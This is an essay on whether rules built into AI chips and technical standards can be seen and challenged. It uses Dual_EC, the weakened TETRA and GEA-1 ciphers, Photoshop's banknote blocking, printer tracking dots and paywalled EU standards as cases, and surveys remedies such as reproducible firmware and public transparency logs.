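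Tamper-evident designs are probably good enough against smuggling, because the harm builds up over many shipments and a penalty a few months later still costs the smuggler money. Inspectors won't see a broken seal in a hostile country, but a chip's failure to answer a ping is also evidence of tampering. The memo's argument is much stronger for a single training run that might be disastrous. But the hardware the memo calls for does not exist, so for the next several years the practical choice is between tamper-evident chips and ordinary ones.

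Ansari suggests using the counters already on chips for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and adding sealed guarantee processors later for cases that need more assurance. Expiring permits could tie the use of such chips to inspections. An owner who turned inspectors away would not receive the next permit, and the chips would stop when the current one ran out. The owner might then try to defeat the permit check, but the refusal would already have warned other states.

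## Who can see and challenge a built-in rule?

If a chip stopped working because it lacked a permit, its owner would want to know which rule the chip had broken, who wrote the rule and who could reverse the refusal. Legal systems have fairly settled answers to these questions, and courts sometimes insist on them. In 2004, Czech customs officers fined a wine importer, Skoma-Lux, under an EU regulation not yet published in Czech. The EU Court of Justice held in 2007 that the authorities could not enforce the regulation against the company, even if the company could have learned of it some other way. A chip, however, enforces a rule whether or not it has been published.

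People subject to a legal rule can normally expect five things: publication, reasons, a named author, a hearing and an appeal. The hearing lets them answer before an official acts against them, or soon afterwards, and the appeal goes to somebody other than that official. Law does not always provide all five. The US Congress, for instance, need not give reasons for a statute, though an agency must explain a regulation. Built-in rules vary much more:

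| | TLS 1.3 | Cloudflare's crawler rules | Firmware checks on NVIDIA's H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full text, free | Policies, but few details of how it detects bots | Overviews only |
| Reasons | Debated on a public mailing list | Company announcements | White papers |
| Named author | An editor and a working group | The company | The company |
| Hearing | Anyone could object to a draft | Operators can apply for verification | None |
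| Appeal | Several levels within the IETF | Whatever Cloudflare offers | Whatever NVIDIA offers |

TLS 1.3 compares well with most statutes in how easily people can see and challenge its rules. Even the H100 has a known maker, Nvidia, so unhappy customers know where to complain, which the users of some other standards did not.

### Dual_EC

In June 2006, NIST published Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. NIST listed two of its own staff as the standard's authors, but the method came from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes reading foreign communications. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write in *Dual EC* that they know of no document published at the time that pointed to the NSA as the source.

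A toy version of the generator can reuse the numbers from the TLS key exchange, with each result being the remainder after division by 23. The public values are 5 and 10, and the secret starting state is 7. The generator raises 5 to the seventh power to get its output, 17. It then raises 10 to the seventh power to get its next state, 14, from which it will output 13. Suppose that whoever chose the 10 had found it by raising 5 to the third power. That person can raise the output 17 to the third power to get 14, the new secret state, and then predict the 13 and every number after it. Anybody else would first have to find the 3, which is impractical when the numbers are large.

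The real method uses points on an elliptic curve, but the trick is the same. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept its equivalent of the 3, but the history is suspicious. In October 2004, John Kelsey, one of the two listed authors, asked where one of the public values came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, replied that the NSA had blocked a safer way of choosing the value and that he was not allowed to discuss that alternative publicly. NIST later let users choose their own values, but a product that did so could not pass the tests for government certification.

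Two researchers at the cryptography company Certicom had found the weakness by January 2005 and apparently did not report it to the committee. The public heard of it in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a conference. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the method in the standard. RSA Security had made the method the default in a widely used software library, although most cryptographers at the time assumed nobody would use it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included setting this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

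A former NSA technical director said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual_EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make it the default. NIST advised against the method in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents Edward Snowden leaked, and dropped it from the standard in 2015. To test how bad the damage could have been, a team that included Bernstein and colleagues replaced the public values with ones whose secret the team knew. They then recovered the generator's state from a connection using one version of RSA's library in less than three seconds.

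### TETRA and GEA-1

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, railways and pipeline operators use around the world. ETSI published most of it but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Buyers of radios with the TEA1 cipher understood that it had an 80-bit key. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and found that TEA1 first compresses this key to 32 bits. An ordinary graphics card tried every 32-bit key in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 400 million years.

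Philips Crypto, a Dutch firm, developed TEA1 in 1996 and 1997 for SAGE, ETSI's group of cryptography experts, according to Crypto Museum. One of the developers said that reducing the key's effective length was mandatory for export approval. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, gave the same reason in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, but would not call the reduction a back door. Asked why nobody had told customers the effective length, he answered that the algorithms were private. He conceded that customers would find it difficult to judge the security of a private algorithm.

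Whether or not the 32-bit weakness counts as a "back door", keeping it secret prevented users from responding to it. A pipeline operator that knew about it could have added its own encryption or bought something else, as people did when the Clinton administration openly announced the Clipper chip's purpose. The secrecy also failed to keep the weakness from foreign governments. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American cable about exports to Iran, which described the radios' encryption as "less than 40-bits".

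GEA-1 encrypted mobile data on GPRS, which gave many people their first internet connection on a phone. SAGE designed the cipher in 1998 with a 64-bit key. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design from an anonymous source, and their paper *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) showed that it offered only 40 bits of security. Two of the cipher's three registers should together have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the set-up procedure allows only 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times fewer. The researchers tried a million random variants of the design and none restricted the starting states nearly as much, so the weakness was almost certainly deliberate. In Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, an ETSI spokesperson said that export regulations had limited the cipher's strength.

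| | Dual_EC | TEA1 | GEA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The NSA, under NIST's name | Philips Crypto, for ETSI's experts | ETSI's experts |
| What users heard | A slow method with extra assurance | An 80-bit key | A 64-bit key |
| What they got | Numbers that the designer could predict | 32 bits | 40 bits |
| Time until the public knew | 14 months to a warning, 7 years to strong evidence | About 26 years | 23 years |
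| Who found out | Microsoft researchers, then journalists | A Dutch security company | University researchers |

The difference in the fourth row is the best evidence here for publishing standards. Anyone could check the warning about Dual_EC against NIST's text, but to examine the other two, outsiders had to break into a radio or wait for a leak. Even so, RSA's customers went on using Dual_EC for six years after the Microsoft talk, because few software buyers read slides from cryptography conferences.

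Weak ciphers also remain in use after they are discovered. ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, yet Beierle and colleagues found it in every phone they tested, including 2018 models from Apple and Samsung. An industry certification scheme added tests for it only in January 2021. ETSI (2023) recommended adding end-to-end encryption on top of TEA1. Two years later, the researchers who had broken TEA1 found that one such product, made by Sepura, cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The reason was apparently export control again, and heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that end customers had not received a clear explanation.

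Murgatroyd had said that governments strongly recommended keeping even TETRA's newest ciphers secret. ETSI has since changed its policy, announcing in November 2023 that its committee had agreed to publish all TETRA ciphers, old and new (ETSI, 2023).

### Banknotes and yellow dots

Some built-in rules stay hidden even though they do not weaken anyone's security. In early 2004, users of Adobe's Photoshop found that the new version refused to open some images of banknotes. Adobe confirmed that it had added detection software from a group of central banks without telling customers. Users received some explanation only when the software refused an image, through a message directing them to a website about the rules for reproducing money. The software also blocked lawful uses. American law lets people print a colour picture of a dollar bill if it is one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than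 a real bill, but Photoshop could not detect what size someone intended to print.

Many colour laser printers add to every page a pattern of yellow dots that are almost invisible without blue light and a magnifying glass. Xerox developed the technique in the 1980s to help investigators trace counterfeit money, and the public learned of it about 20 years later. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from one Xerox model and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Pages unrelated to counterfeiting, such as political leaflets and anonymous complaints, carry the dots too.

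People discovered Photoshop's rule within months because it stopped them from doing something, while the printers' rule stayed hidden for about two decades because it only recorded information. An AI chip that reports is less dangerous to its owner than one that can shut down, but a manufacturer could hide the reporting much more easily, so reporting needs stronger guarantees of disclosure.

### Paying to read the law

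A rule can also be public in principle but expensive to read. Standards bodies own the copyright in the EU's harmonised standards and have traditionally sold the text, even though it has legal effect. *Is it really all about the money?*, a commentary on the resulting dispute, notes that the bodies rely on these sales to finance their work. High prices also reduce scrutiny. Dual_EC appeared in paid American and ISO standards as well as NIST's free standard, and Kelsey later said that public review of the paid American standards was "not very public".

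Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and codes online, and an Irish group asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal on 5 March 2024. It held that such standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The court did not abolish copyright in the standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed the same day.

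Standards bodies have read the ruling narrowly. In early 2026, 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards from CEN and CENELEC were harmonised, according to KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*. The German standards body, DIN, offered 446 of the harmonised standards free, about one in eight, but visitors could only read them on screen, not download or print them. That is enough for a parent checking a toy, but inconvenient for an engineer testing a product against a long document. Slovenia has gone further and uses tax revenue to make harmonised standards free.

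Two later disputes concern international standards. In December 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the Commission over its decision to release some of their standards. One of their complaints was that the Commission had not consulted them, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025). On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice decided a case about the ISO methods that EU law prescribes for measuring cigarette emissions. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* reports that people must have free and effective access to such standards, and that the EU must bear the cost because its legislators made them compulsory. This seems the fairest arrangement, since standards bodies still need money to write new ones.

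The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act's harmonised standards once the Commission cites them. A rejected job applicant could then read for free what a recruitment system has to log, but that would not by itself let them see the log or the program that made the decision.

### Citron and Diver on legitimate code

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron drew her main examples from government computer systems that decided who received benefits. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into one such system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The programmers had unintentionally mistranslated the law, and no official had approved the result as a rule.

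American law has one set of safeguards for making a rule, such as public notice and comment, and another for applying it to a person, such as a hearing. Citron argued that neither set fits automated systems, because a programmer makes and applies a rule at the same time. She proposed that systems keep an audit trail showing which rules produced each decision, and that agencies publish and test source code. A hearing officer who relied on a computer's answer would have to explain why. She also wanted agencies not to automate decisions that need discretion.

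Citron was writing about governments, which owe due process under the US Constitution. Private companies generally do not, and they write most of the rules in chips. Laurence Diver, a legal scholar, addresses this gap in *Digisprudence* (2022). He argues that code which regulates people should meet standards of legitimacy whoever wrote it, and that designers have to provide for them while building the product, because an owner cannot add them later. His criteria are:

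- transparency about where a rule came from, what it is for and how it operates
- choice, so that the user can configure the product or decline part of it
- delay, so that the user has time to notice and respond before the rule takes effect
- oversight by people able to examine the code
- contestability, meaning a practical way to challenge what the code has done

Delay is the most original of these criteria, and it would be easy to add to a chip. A permit system could warn the owner two weeks before it slowed the chip down. Choice is much harder to reconcile with export controls, because a smuggler would choose not to be tracked. NVIDIA's location software met the choice criterion while it was optional, but not for cloud providers once they had to install it. A legislature could reasonably decide that security justifies the loss, but Diver's list at least shows what the owner has lost.

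### Secret law and testable code

Law often falls short of its own ideal that rules should be public. From 2006, a secret American court accepted the government's argument that a statute allowing it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation covered the call records of nearly everyone in the country. Anyone could read the statute, but hardly anyone knew how the government interpreted it until Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. An appeals court held in 2015 that the statute had never authorised the programme. Beierle and colleagues quote a survey which found that, under French export rules in the 1990s, the conditions for approving a cipher were not public and the responsible office gave no reasons for its decisions. These undisclosed conditions contributed to the hidden weakness in GEA-1.

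Published code has an advantage over any statute because people can run it to see what it does. A cryptographer can give a published cipher a million inputs and see exactly how it handles each one, but nobody can test a judge's reading of a statute on that many cases. How police enforce a law is even harder to observe. Drivers can read the speed limit on a sign, but not how far over it the local police will let them go, whereas a speed limiter applies the same rule to everyone.

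Critics argue that publishing a rule helps people evade it, and for some rules they are right. Meijer and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Ping-based location checks can meet this standard, because someone who knows how they work still cannot make a signal travel faster. A classifier used to detect undeclared training runs probably cannot, since a developer who knew its thresholds could stay just below them. Regulators who use classifiers could still publish their purpose, their error rates and how to challenge a result.

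### Remedies, and what each one reveals

An open root-of-trust design lets outsiders look for hidden functions in the logic that a chip's security depends on. AMD and NVIDIA helped develop Caliptra, one such design, but that does not make the rest of their chips open. In the H20 dispute, NVIDIA could have offered China an open design to inspect instead of only a denial, although inspecting a design cannot reveal what a factory added.

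*Reproducible* firmware lets outsiders check whether a chip is running the published source code. Anyone who compiles the code gets a file identical to the manufacturer's, so its hash should match the one in the chip's attestation report. Intel publishes source code for the main software module of TDX, its system for confidential virtual machines, with instructions for reproducing the file. AMD published the source code of its equivalent, the SEV firmware, in 2023. Both run on the ordinary processors that sit beside AI accelerators. NVIDIA released its Linux kernel driver as open source in 2022 but continued to supply the GPU's own firmware as a signed file without source code. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it also intended to publish the code of the program that reports to its fleet-monitoring service.

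A manufacturer could still sign a special version of the firmware for one customer, perhaps under a secret order. A public log makes this hard to hide. The manufacturer must add the hash of every signed version to a list that it can extend but not edit, and devices refuse any version not on the list. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole list. A device can therefore confirm that a version is among a million entries by checking about 20 hashes. Web browsers have used such logs to catch false website certificates since the 2010s.

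Apple applies the idea to Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs AI models on servers with Apple's own chips. An iPhone will send a request only to a server whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. NVIDIA publishes reference hashes for its firmware. This is useful but weaker, because NVIDIA runs the service that supplies the hashes and has not described it as a log that outsiders can check for deletions or special versions.

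Independent auditors can check secrets that a company will not publish. Since 2023, the Open Compute Project has run a scheme, with help from Google and Microsoft, in which approved security firms review firmware and publish a short report that includes the firmware's hash. But auditors find only what they look for. One version of the OpenSSL library passed NIST's certification even though its Dual_EC random number generator failed its own self-test every time, so apparently nobody had tried to use it. The certifiers also insisted on the NSA's values for the generator, which kept its back door in place.

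None of these measures helps an owner whose legitimate chip has stopped by mistake. That owner needs someone who will hear an explanation and has the power to issue a new permit. The main AI chipmakers do not appear to offer such an appeal for rules in their firmware. Appeals would also cost more than the automatic checks. At the earlier example's rate of 1,000 false failures a day, half-hour appeals would require about 63 full-time reviewers. The reviewers' records would show how often the rule was wrong and about whom, which cannot be learned from source code.
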